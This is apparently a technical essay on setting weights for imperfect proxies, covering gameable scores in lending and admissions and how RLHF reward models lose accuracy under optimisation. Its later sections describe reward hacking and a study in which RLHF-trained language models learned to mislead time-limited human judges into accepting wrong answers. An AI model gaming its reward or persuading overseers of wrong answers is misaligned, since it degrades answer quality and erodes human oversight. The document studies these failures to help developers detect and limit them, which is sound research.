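Finding the best weight from scores alone would be slow. With k = 0.5, average scores on the road at weights of 0.13 and 0.26 differ by only 0.9 points per game. If the agent crashes in about 6% of its games, a designer would need more than 8,000 games at each weight to make that difference twice its standard error. Accuracy is 79.5% at the first weight and 74% at the second, and about 470 independent predictions at each would be enough to detect that difference by the same standard. In practice the designer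 would need more, because moves within a game aren't independent.

A designer also has to decide how to use the measurements. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies a procedure in which the designer tries a range of settings, fits a simple model of how people respond, and chooses the setting that is best according to that model. The paper examines how much harm results if the model has the wrong form. In one example, the true response is curved and the fitted one is a straight line.

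Suppose accuracy follows the late-falling curve with p = 2, for which the best weight is 0.29. The designer knows the starting accuracy, tries weights spread evenly from 0 to 1 and fits a straight line. With plenty of data, the fitted k is 0.375 and the chosen weight is 0.17, which loses only half a percentage point of return. If the designer tries weights only between 0 and 0.5, the line fits better near the best weight. The fitted k is then 0.19, the chosen weight is 0.35 and the loss is a tenth of a percentage point.

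Lin and Zrnic proved that the loss is at most twice the sum of two errors. The first is the largest gap between the true return and the return under the best-fitting model at any setting. The second comes from having limited data. In the example with weights from 0 to 1, the largest gap is 10.6 points, at w = 1, so the bound is about 21 points. The actual loss is far smaller because the fit is worst at a weight the designer would never choose.

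They recommend fitted models mainly because searching without one can take far more data. This argument is strong when a system has many settings but weak when it has a single weight. The error of the model-free method they use for comparison shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(d + 1)), where n is the number of trials and d is the number of settings. With one setting, the error shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as for the fitted model, so a designer choosing a single weight loses little by trying several values and comparing the results.

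### Choosing a weight while k is uncertain

Often a designer has to release something before running such a trial. Suppose k could be 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely. The best weights for these values are 0.65, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.06. At any given weight, the return falls in proportion to k, so the weight that is best for the average k also has the highest average return. The average k is 0.46, which gives a weight of 0.14. Using the average of the four best weights, 0.275, would lose over 90% of the average gain over complete altruism.

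A cautious designer might instead choose the weight that performs best in the worst case within some distance of their best guess. Xue and Sun (2024) develop this approach in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* for cases where the model of people's response is wrong. For a best guess of k = 0.5 and a worst case of 0.75, the weight is 0.09. If k could be as high as 1, the weight is 0.06.

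The designer can also choose the weight that minimises the largest possible regret, meaning the return lost compared with the best weight for the true k. If k lies between 0.1 and 1, this means setting the weight as if k were 0.32, the geometric mean of the two ends. The weight is then 0.20, and the regret is at most 1.7 percentage points. This is a sensible choice for someone who knows the range of k but not which values in it are more likely.

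These calculations all assume that deference is safe, but the worst-case weight of 0.06 brings the agent close to the point where the real agent got stuck. Before using such a low weight, a designer should at least check in simulation that the agent still reaches its destination. If deference can also fail, being as altruistic as possible is no longer the best plan for the worst case. With k as high as 1 and j as high as 0.5, the worst-case weight rises from 0.06 to 0.35.

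## What weight should a score get when the people scored can game it?

The designer of the road-game agent had to guess or measure how fast the human model would lose accuracy. When people game a score, a designer can instead calculate the decline from how much money or effort gaming takes and how much people gain by it. Since sellers buy fake reviews only because ratings count, a shopping site should give ratings less weight than it would if nobody cheated. In most cases, the weight should also be lower than the one the site would get by fitting fresh data, even if those data include all the fakes.

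### A score that people can push up

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give each person two hidden characteristics. One is quality, q, which the designer wants to know. The other is gaming ability, g. For a seller, quality could be the average rating that genuine buyers would give, and gaming ability is how cheaply and willingly the seller buys fakes. The designer sees only the score and uses it to make a decision, such as how prominently to display the product:

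decision = w × score + constant.

Each extra point of score improves the seller's position by w. Frankel and Kartik assume that each further point of gaming costs more than the last, and that this cost climbs more slowly for people with more gaming ability. People keep gaming until the next point costs as much as it brings in, which gives

score = q + m × w × g,

where m is how easy the score is for everyone to manipulate. If w is zero, nobody games and the score equals quality. As w rises, the score's accuracy, meaning here its correlation with quality, falls. So the weight itself damages the proxy, as it did in the two-player rule.

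The designer wants the decision to equal quality and loses the square of any difference. If everyone had the same gaming ability, gaming wouldn't hurt accuracy at all, because every score would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract it through the constant. The harm comes from differences in gaming ability, which make it hard to tell a good product from a well-gamed one. Suppose that gaming ability is unrelated to quality, and measure the loss in units of the variance of quality. With the best constant, it is

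loss = (1 − w)² + s × w⁴, with s = m² × var(g) / var(q).

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. The weight w appears to the fourth power because a higher w makes people game more and makes the designer respond more to the points they gain by gaming. The number s measures manipulability. If s = 1, gaming varies as much as quality does when the score has full weight.

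### Three ways to set the weight

A naive designer fits the rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game the score. In those data the score equals quality, so the designer gives it a weight of 1.

Once people respond, the designer can collect new data and fit the rule again. The best straight-line weight is again the shrinkage weight, the target's share of the score's variance. The error now comes from gaming, and its variance is s × w² times the variance of quality. The refitted weight is therefore 1 / (1 + s × w²). But a new weight changes how much people game, so the designer has to refit again. The process can stop only at a weight that reproduces itself, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point. Setting w equal to 1 / (1 + s × w²) and rearranging gives

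1 − w = s × w³.

The third designer predicts how people will respond to each possible weight, picks the one with the lowest loss and sticks to it. The slope of the loss is −2(1 − w) + 4s × w³, and it is zero when

1 − w = 2s × w³.

The two equations differ only by a factor of 2, which comes from the designer's taking into account that a lower weight will reduce gaming. Solving them for several values of s gives these weights and losses:

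| Manipulability (s) | Loss at naive weight (w = 1) | Fixed-point weight | Loss at fixed point | Best weight | Loss at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.078 | 0.87 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.42 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.39 | 0.607 | 0.32 | 0.567 |

A designer who ignores the score and treats everyone as average has a loss of 1 in every row. The naive designer does no better at s = 1, and does far worse when the score is easier to manipulate. Even at s = 10, the score is worth using with a weight of about a third.

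Most of the improvement comes from accounting for gaming at all. At s = 1, moving from the naive weight to the fixed point cuts the loss by 68%, and moving from the fixed point to the best weight cuts the remaining loss by 9%. That 9% is about the largest cut the second step can make at any s, as long as quality and gaming ability are unrelated. The weight also doesn't need to be exact, since at s = 1 any weight between 0.49 and 0.68 does at least as well as the fixed point.

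### Why refitting still gives too much weight

A lower weight helps even though the designer is already using the data as well as possible at the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik explain this by splitting the loss into two parts. The first comes from missing information, because even the best line through the data leaves some differences in quality unexplained. The second comes from misusing the data, which happens when the designer doesn't follow that line.

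The loss from misuse is zero at the fixed point, which is its minimum, so a small cut in the weight adds almost nothing to it. The same cut improves the information straight away because people game the score less. At s = 1, lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the loss from missing information by 0.060 and increases the loss from misuse by 0.031. Below 0.59, further cuts increase the loss from misuse faster than they reduce the loss from missing information.

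The best weight is hard to keep, because the data will always seem to show that it is wrong. With w = 0.59 in place, an analyst who fits the latest data gets a weight of 0.74. That is correct for the people in the data, who gamed only as much as a weight of 0.59 made worthwhile. If the designer then raises the weight to 0.74, people will game more.

Competition makes commitment harder still. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that don't, and that a single college has little influence on how much students prepare for an admissions test that hundreds of colleges use. They therefore take the fixed point as a forecast of how a competitive market will behave. A dominant search engine or shopping site can commit more easily, because people are gaming its rule in particular.

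Refitting may not reach the fixed point. In the example, it settles only if s is below 4. At s = 10, it ends up alternating between weights of about 0.89 and 0.11. The high weight causes heavy gaming, so the next fit gives the low weight. Gaming then falls, and the following fit gives the high weight again. Each time the weight is high, the loss is about 6.2, about six times the loss from ignoring the score.

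Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found the same kind of cycle in a simulation of a score based on three behaviours. After a thousand rounds of refitting, the loss was still swinging between roughly 1,100 and 8,400, compared with 6.9 for a rule designed to allow for gaming in advance. Yet each refitted rule had a loss below 2 on its own training data.

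Refitting works better when the old data are kept. In another simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) fitted each new rule to the data from all earlier rounds. The loss fell from nearly 4,000 to 8.4 after two refits and to 1.96 after a thousand, close to the 1.94 of the rule that anticipated gaming. Nearly all the damage came in the first rounds, and it was much smaller when they started from a rule that anticipated gaming, even with badly wrong estimates of what gaming costs. The loss then started at 10.8 and fell to 2.5 after two refits. A designer who can't measure much in advance can therefore reasonably start with a rough guess about gaming and then refit.

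If Frankel and Kartik's model holds, one refit is enough to find the best weight. Suppose a designer starts at w = 1 and refitting on fresh data gives a weight of 0.5. The refitted weight is 1 / (1 + s × w²), so s must be 1, and the designer can move directly to the best weight, 0.59. This requires knowing the true quality of some people who were scored after the rule took effect. A lender gets that information when loans fall due, but a shopping site might have to test products itself.

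### When good people are better at gaming

The correlation between quality and gaming ability could have either sign. Frankel and Kartik suggest that it is probably positive for admissions tests, because richer families can pay both for good schools and for test preparation. For online sellers it is probably negative, which fits the finding by He and colleagues that mostly low-quality products use fake reviews. If the correlation is r, the loss becomes

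loss = (1 − w)² + s × w⁴ − 2r × √s × (1 − w) × w².

At s = 1, a correlation of 0.5 gives a best weight of 0.61 and a loss of 0.15, while a correlation of −0.5 gives a best weight of 0.56 and a loss of 0.43. So the correlation greatly affects how useful the score is but hardly changes the weight it should get. When s is below about 0.56, a higher correlation lowers the best weight instead of raising it.

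Commitment helps more when the correlation is negative. It cuts the fixed-point loss by 19% at a correlation of −0.5 and by 4% at +0.5. In the most extreme case Frankel and Kartik consider, the correlation is close to −1 and √s is just above a quarter. The only fixed point is then at a weight of about 4, where low-quality people game so much more than others that everyone's score is nearly the same. A designer who committed to a weight of about 2 would match quality almost perfectly.

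That weight is above 1, so the advice to trust the score less than the naive designer does doesn't always hold. When weak candidates do more of the gaming, scores bunch together, and a one-point difference in score reflects a difference of more than one point in quality. If gaming is mild enough, the designer should use a weight above 1 to restore those differences. For a correlation of −0.5 and s = 0.01, the best weight is about 1.035. Frankel and Kartik proved that the best weight is still below the fixed point for every correlation strictly between −1 and 1, provided the fixed-point weight is positive.

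### When the designer wants something else

That proof assumes the designer cares only about quality. But an employer who scores people on a trial project may also value the ability to game the score, if it will help in the job. Giving the score more weight makes it a better guide to gaming ability but a worse guide to quality. Frankel and Kartik work out when the employer should go above the fixed point, assuming the two are uncorrelated. With m = 1, the employer should do so if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the employer is trying to predict.

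A designer may also want to change what people do. If studying for a test teaches students something, a school has a reason to give the test more weight than its accuracy alone would justify. But a higher weight can encourage cheating as well as learning. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who face a pass mark and choose between gaming, real improvement and doing nothing. In the model, some people who could guarantee a pass by improving choose to game instead, because gaming takes less effort and might work.

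If the designer cares about the effort people waste on gaming, the weight should be lower. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the effort by a quarter. A government deciding who gets a benefit has more reason to care about this waste than a company does.

### When people want the score to be right

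Computer scientists study gaming under the name strategic classification, usually for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They normally assume that the system is designed to predict correctly, while the people it scores want favourable predictions. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) argue that this assumption leaves out services such as search engines and recommendation systems, whose users also want correct predictions. For example, someone who doesn't like horror films gains nothing by tricking a film service into recommending them.

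Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned if some rule is more accurate on the data people have altered than any available rule is on the original data. In one of their examples, each user has a rough idea of the right answer and adjusts her profile to get it. Her changes add a little information about her to the system's extensive data on people in general. Openness about the rule then helps the system too, because users who understand the rule can make more useful changes. Users' changes can still reduce accuracy if they are wrong about themselves and the system can't correct for it.

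The case for a low weight can then reverse completely. As an illustration, suppose a film service's profile of each user equals her true taste plus an error, and that errors start out varying as much as tastes do. Users correct more of the error the more the profile matters, up to half of it at full weight. The loss is

(1 − w)² + w² × (1 − w/2)².

The fixed point is a weight of 0.70, with a loss of 0.30, whereas the best weight is 1, with a loss of 0.25. Fresh data are now misleading in the opposite direction. With w = 1, refitting would give 0.8, and if the service switched to that weight, its users would put less effort into their profiles.

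We don't know how much real users would correct in this example, and Levanon and Rosenfeld's own recommendation experiment used real fashion data but simulated users. Many systems also have both kinds of user. For example, people searching for a plumber want accurate results, but the plumbers want to be listed first.

### Scores built from several features

Most scores combine several features, some of which are easier to game than others. A borrower can pay down a credit card the week before applying for a loan, but can't quickly acquire a ten-year credit history. Frankel and Kartik's result suggests cutting the weight most for the features that are easiest to manipulate.

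*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies a case in which one party builds the score and another uses it to make a decision, as when a credit bureau supplies scores to a lender. The bureau can commit to a formula, but the lender will always make whatever decision looks best once it sees the score. Ball finds that the most accurate score underweights some features to discourage gaming and overweights others so that it is still correct on average.

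An extension of the earlier example shows why both changes are needed. Suppose a lender has one feature that borrowers can game, with s = 1, and another that they can't game but that contains random noise as variable as quality itself. The table compares three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Weight on gameable feature | Weight on noisy feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features and refits | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
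| Lender sees only the bureau's score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Lender commits to its own rule | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

Given how much borrowers game in the middle row, an analyst with access to both features would want a weight of 0.65 on the gameable feature and 0.18 on the noisy one. The bureau's formula gives the gameable feature less weight than that and the noisy one more. If the bureau only cut the gameable feature's weight, scores would differ too little between good and bad borrowers. The lender would then react more strongly to each point, which would bring back some of the gaming. Raising the noisy feature's weight removes the lender's reason to do so.

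The lender makes more accurate decisions when it has less information. Ball likewise finds that the decision-maker prefers the score to seeing all the features, because the score eases the decision-maker's commitment problem. In the example, the bureau achieves over two-thirds of what full commitment would. The bureau needs at least two features to do this, because with only one the lender could undo any change of scale.

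### A test with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule of this kind with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modelled their app on lenders that use people's phone behaviour to decide whom to lend to. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out one such lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day.

Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people according to what it guessed about them. At first it only recorded behaviour, such as calls and texts. Then it offered randomly chosen payments for changing one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed which behaviours were easy to fake. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to a payment as the number of people they called during working hours did. People also differed a lot in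 gaming ability, and in Frankel and Kartik's model such differences are what make a gamed score less accurate. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, say, that they had a high income. Björkegren and colleagues compared two kinds of rule, each limited to three behaviours. The standard rule used the behaviours that had best predicted the characteristic in the weeks without payments. The robust rule accounted for how people would respond. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents per outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust rule cut these amounts to 0.54 and 0.11 cents. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

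The researchers randomly assigned each person a rule. They also randomized whether the person saw the full formula with an earnings calculator or was told only what the app was predicting. The errors below are the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all the characteristics it predicted.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | 3.66 | 3.74 |
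| Model's forecast with the formula disclosed | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual error, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). Compared with using the standard rule undisclosed, disclosing it raised the error by 23%, while switching to the robust rule and disclosing that raised it by 9.3%. The standard rule did slightly better on the original data, so a designer who had compared the two rules on that data would have chosen it.

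The model forecast the robust rule's error much more accurately than the standard rule's. It predicted that disclosure would more than double the standard rule's error, but people's gaming raised it far less. They had only a week to respond to each challenge, so they might have done more damage with practice. Still, a designer who relied on the forecast would have greatly overestimated the threat from gaming.

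The results for income alone are weak. The robust rule's error was 5% lower when the formula was disclosed, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so even without gaming, a rule that paid everyone the same would have been only about 1% less accurate.

The experiment shows that anticipating gaming works better than ignoring it, which is the larger of the two steps in Frankel and Kartik's model. It didn't include a rule refitted to gamed data, so it can't show whether commitment works better than the fixed point. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two only in simulation, using the costs they had measured. Refitting came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For guessing intelligence, it eventually did worse than never refitting.

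Secrecy worked better than either disclosed rule. People who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that lowered their pay. When they saw the formula, 75% went in the direction that raised their pay. A designer who can keep a formula secret may have little need to lower the score's weight. But people can work a formula out over time, as the fraudster with the SIM cards did, and the law may require a lender to explain its decisions.

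Measuring the cost of gaming took months of payments to participants, but a cheaper method may work nearly as well for some purposes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour if paid. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, the online appendix to their *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) reports that, according to their model, rules based on the guesses would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement in predicting income that rules based on the measured costs would. The guesses gave no improvement in predicting intelligence, though even the measured costs lowered the predicted error by only 0.3%.

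## How fast do learned reward models lose accuracy during training?

A reward model can lose accuracy even if nobody tries to game it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the language model moves away from the kind of answers that people compared to build the reward model. The loss can be severe, but there is no general rate. In one experiment, a small reward model did barely better than a coin toss on average over 2,000 training steps. In another, a much larger judge's accuracy held steady for 100 steps.

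In this section, accuracy means the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the target. Random guessing gets 50%. Unless stated otherwise, the answers come from the language model at the point in training when accuracy is measured.

### Measurements during training

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts under stronger and weaker KL penalties, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

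Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked the decline during training on the same kind of task. A language model wrote two summaries for each of 116,000 posts, and a large reward model, serving as the gold reward, picked the better one. The researchers trained a smaller reward model on those choices, then used it to train the language model. Every 50 steps, they took new summaries from the language model and checked how often the two reward models agreed on which of two summaries was better.

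They repeated this with more preference pairs per post. The table shows accuracy averaged over the training run and how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one. Before this training, the Pythia model won 16% of these comparisons and the Qwen model won 27%.

| Model | Preference pairs | Average accuracy | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 116,000 | 52.9% | 21% |
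| | 580,000 | 58.3% | 63% |
| | 1.2 million | 57.3% | 55% |
| | 2.3 million | 59.8% | 64% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 116,000 | 65.8% | 67% |
| | 580,000 | 66.9% | 95% |
| | 1.2 million | 68.2% | 94% |
| | 2.3 million | 69.5% | 95% |

In the first row, accuracy fell towards 50% as the KL divergence grew. The gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the small reward model's scores kept rising. One of the resulting summaries began "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl/ situation changed". The gold model scored it −8.56 and scored the human-written summary of the same post −0.44.

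Ono and colleagues also compared Pythia reward models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Both started about equally accurate, but the smaller one lost accuracy much faster. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers used a different gold model for each. They also used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger one. A lower penalty should let the policy drift further, so that difference probably doesn't explain why the larger model lost accuracy more slowly. The gap between Pythia and Qwen in the table is harder to interpret, since the Qwen run had ten times the KL coefficient and a quarter as many steps.

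Accuracy can fall even if the reward model's errors haven't grown, because training can make the answers more alike in quality, as with the range restriction described earlier. If true quality and the reward model's errors both follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, accuracy is 75%. If the variance of quality then shrinks to 0.1 and the errors stay the same, accuracy drops to 60%. But errors that are pure noise would leave average quality unchanged. Quality collapsed in the Pythia run, so the reward model must have been giving its high scores to worse answers.

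### Why a fit to old answers fails on new ones

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the decline to covariate shift, in which a model's inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. Here the inputs are answers, and the reward model has to score kinds of answers that were rare in its training data, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

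A reward model that can represent human preferences exactly will learn them from enough old answers and apply them correctly to new ones. But real reward models are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the old answers, and a different one may be best for the new answers.

As an illustration, suppose the ideal summary is 50 words long and quality falls with the square of the distance from 50. The reward model can only represent a straight line, so it has to treat longer summaries as always better or always worse. If people compared summaries of between 10 and 50 words, longer was better every time, and that is what the reward model learns. Training then pushes the lengths up:

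| Lengths the language model produces | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|
| 10 to 50 words | 100% |
| 20 to 60 words | 88% |
| 30 to 70 words | 50% |
| 40 to 80 words | 12% |
| 50 to 90 words | 0% |

Another million comparisons of short summaries wouldn't change any of these numbers. A line fitted to summaries of 50 to 90 words would slope the other way. Accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply, so a developer who checked only the first two rows would badly underestimate the later decline. Average quality is highest in the middle row, where accuracy has fallen to 50%.

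Ackermann and colleagues prove the general point about unlimited data and demonstrate it in a small simulation. In the simulation, an answer is a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked points well where training started, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the chosen points moved, and the true reward rose and then fell.

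Their evidence from language models is less direct. Correcting the reward model for the shift improved the trained model's win rate, but in one comparison, changing only the KL penalty produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Ono and colleagues' results partly fit the account. Twenty times as much data raised the Pythia reward model's average accuracy by only 7 percentage points, as expected if the model couldn't represent the preferences. But most of that gain came from the first fivefold increase, so a shortage of data also limited accuracy. With more than a million pairs, the reward model overfit.

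### A judge that stayed calibrated

In one experiment, the decline didn't appear. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems. The reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers logged them, so they could check its estimates for all 25,600 answers the model gave over 100 training steps.

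The researchers measured calibration rather than the share of pairs ranked correctly. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being correct are correct. When they grouped the answers by score, the average gap between the judge's probability and the true success rate was 7.4 percentage points. That figure pools the whole run, so it can't show whether calibration changed during training. But the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's true success rate throughout, whereas over-optimisation would produce a growing overestimate. On separate test problems, the model improved from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost matching the 76.9% it reached when rewarded using the correct answers.

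This is good evidence that a reward can stay accurate under some optimisation, but the conditions were much easier than in the summary experiment. The judge was about 15 times the size of the language model, whereas Ono and colleagues used reward models the same size as their language model. The run was a twentieth as long as the Pythia run. Maths answers are also either right or wrong, so style has less influence on the score. Agnihotri and Kapoor did only one run with each reward, and their company built the judge.

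Calibration is also a weak test of a reward. A judge that gave every answer the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for training. This judge, however, scored the correct answer higher about 96% of the time when given one correct and one incorrect answer from anywhere in the run. Some of that success comes from telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help training, because training compares answers to the same problem. In groups of eight answers with only one correct, the judge scored that one highest 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

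The judge was overconfident when the researchers trained on hard problems only. It gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The researchers had calibrated it on problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration didn't carry over. Optimisation doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence, since the share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9–10% throughout training. A reward model can therefore be inaccurate from the first step because the training prompts differ from those used to calibrate it.

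### When the human judge gets worse

All of these figures compare a reward with a gold model or an answer key. In practice the target is human approval, and training can also make people's judgements less reliable. Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), giving people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programming tasks.

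Approval can become much weaker evidence that an answer is correct when people approve more wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and people approve 80% of those. If they also approve 40% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 67% chance of being correct. If they approve 64% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 56%.

If developers check a reward model against quick human judgements of the trained model's answers, the reward model and the judges can make the same mistakes, and accuracy will look stable while the answers get worse. The check needs judges who have more time, better tools or access to the correct answers. The study limited people's time, and they would probably have caught more errors with an hour to run a program or reread a text.

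*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) cites these results as a shift from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones, and gives a mathematical reason why such a shift could be abrupt. If two different answers have almost the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can reverse which one is best. For example, a truthful answer and a misleading one might be equally likely before training. If the misleading answer's score rises from 0.01 below the truthful one's to 0.01 above it, the trained model's chance of giving the misleading answer rises from 47.5% to 52.5% with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and from almost zero to almost 100% with a coefficient of 0.001.

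Xu proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping answers varied, prevents such jumps. With two equally likely answers, the KL penalty has the same effect. The theory describes the model that training would eventually reach, and real training may approach it gradually. Still, the theory is a reason not to assume that accuracy will fall smoothly when the penalty is very low.

### Errors that do no harm

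A reward model can also be wrong about many answers without damaging the result. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which answers gain probability during training. In their simplest setting there is one prompt, and an answer's score changes its own log-odds at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its score − the model's average score).

Wrong scores are usually harmless when they fall below the model's average score. If a poor answer deserves −0.9 but gets −0.5 while the average is 0, training still makes it less likely. The exception is an excellent answer scored below average, because the model learns to avoid it.

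Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very unlikely answers also barely affect training if those answers start out rare enough, but the allowed starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time. For errors of size 1 and features of length 1, keeping the result within 5% of error-free training requires the affected answers to have a combined starting probability below about 1 in 220,000 after one unit of training time, and below about 1 in 5 billion after two. These are worst-case limits, and real training may tolerate higher starting probabilities, but they are a reason not to dismiss a flaw because it is rare at the start. In the three-answer example from Gans, the answer that took over had a starting probability of 2%.

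More surprisingly, some reward model errors speed up training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 40%, and all the others are worth −1. The average is −0.26. With perfectly accurate scores, the formula gives the mediocre answer a push about 34 times as strong as the best one's. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost always, and this can last for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer scores above average, and training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

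A real language model showed a similar pattern. Each prompt came with two instructions about the form of the answer, such as starting with a verb, and only answers that followed both counted as correct. Giving half marks for following one instruction sometimes left the model following only the easier one, while giving no marks for partial success could teach it to follow both. When the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both schemes tended to work well. But in some cases where one instruction was much easier, half marks worked and all-or-nothing marking failed.

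The proofs assume a simplified model and exactly calculated updates, so a developer can't use them to work out what proportion of a real reward model's errors is harmless. They do show that errors don't cause damage at a fixed rate, because the same mistake can be harmful, irrelevant or useful depending on how likely the answer is and what the alternatives are.

### Why test scores predict training poorly

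Developers usually measure accuracy before training, on a fixed set of answer pairs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. For each pairing, they compared how much the gold reward rose when they optimised the proxy and when they optimised the gold model itself.

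More accurate reward models generally gave better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different outcomes, and on maths prompts the correlation for reinforcement learning was only about 0.15.

These correlations may overstate how well the test works, because the ten reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 more varied existing reward models, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 and in some cases negative. Correlations were usually higher, but still below 0.4, for a modified measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below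 the language model's average.

Wen and colleagues found that taking test answers from the language model a developer plans to train didn't consistently help. The correlation rose slightly for reinforcement learning, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. Accuracy on the model's own answers may still matter, because the test used answers from before optimisation and the problems arise in the answers the model gives afterwards.

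Another of their results supports that interpretation. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one. For best-of-n, which changes the answers less, the most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. In both cases, accuracy was most useful when measured on the range of answers that optimisation was about to reach. Calibration error was almost uninformative, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

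Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the only problem were independent, normally distributed noise. Accuracy would then determine the shrinkage weight from the theory of selection exactly. They solved the relation numerically, but it also has a simple form, with the angle in radians:

w = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5)).

The formula gives a weight of 0.5 at 75% accuracy, 0.21 at 65% and only 0.02 at 55%, so a reward model with accuracy near 50% deserves much less weight than its accuracy suggests. The Pythia reward model's average accuracy of 52.9% would justify a weight below 0.01, and the Qwen model's 65.8% would justify 0.23.

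Real reward models don't follow the formula closely. Wen and colleagues found almost no fall in gold reward with one gold model, however many answers they sampled. With another, the gold reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent, normally distributed noise can't produce such a fall.

### The accuracy that should set the weight

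Training can make a language model worse even while its reward model ranks more than half of answer pairs correctly, because this measure of accuracy ignores how much true value each mistake loses. Suppose a language model gives five answers equally often. Four have true values of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63, and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The fifth has a true value of 0.10 and a score of 5. The reward model ranks six of the ten pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 60%. But the covariance between score and true value is −0.2, and the average true value falls if training pushes any further towards high scores.

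As with selection, the slope of the target on the score is the useful measure for setting a weight. In the example, the slope is about −0.1, so further increases in the score should get zero weight. A developer should estimate the slope on the language model's current answers, compare only answers to the same prompt, and use judgements more reliable than those that trained the reward model.

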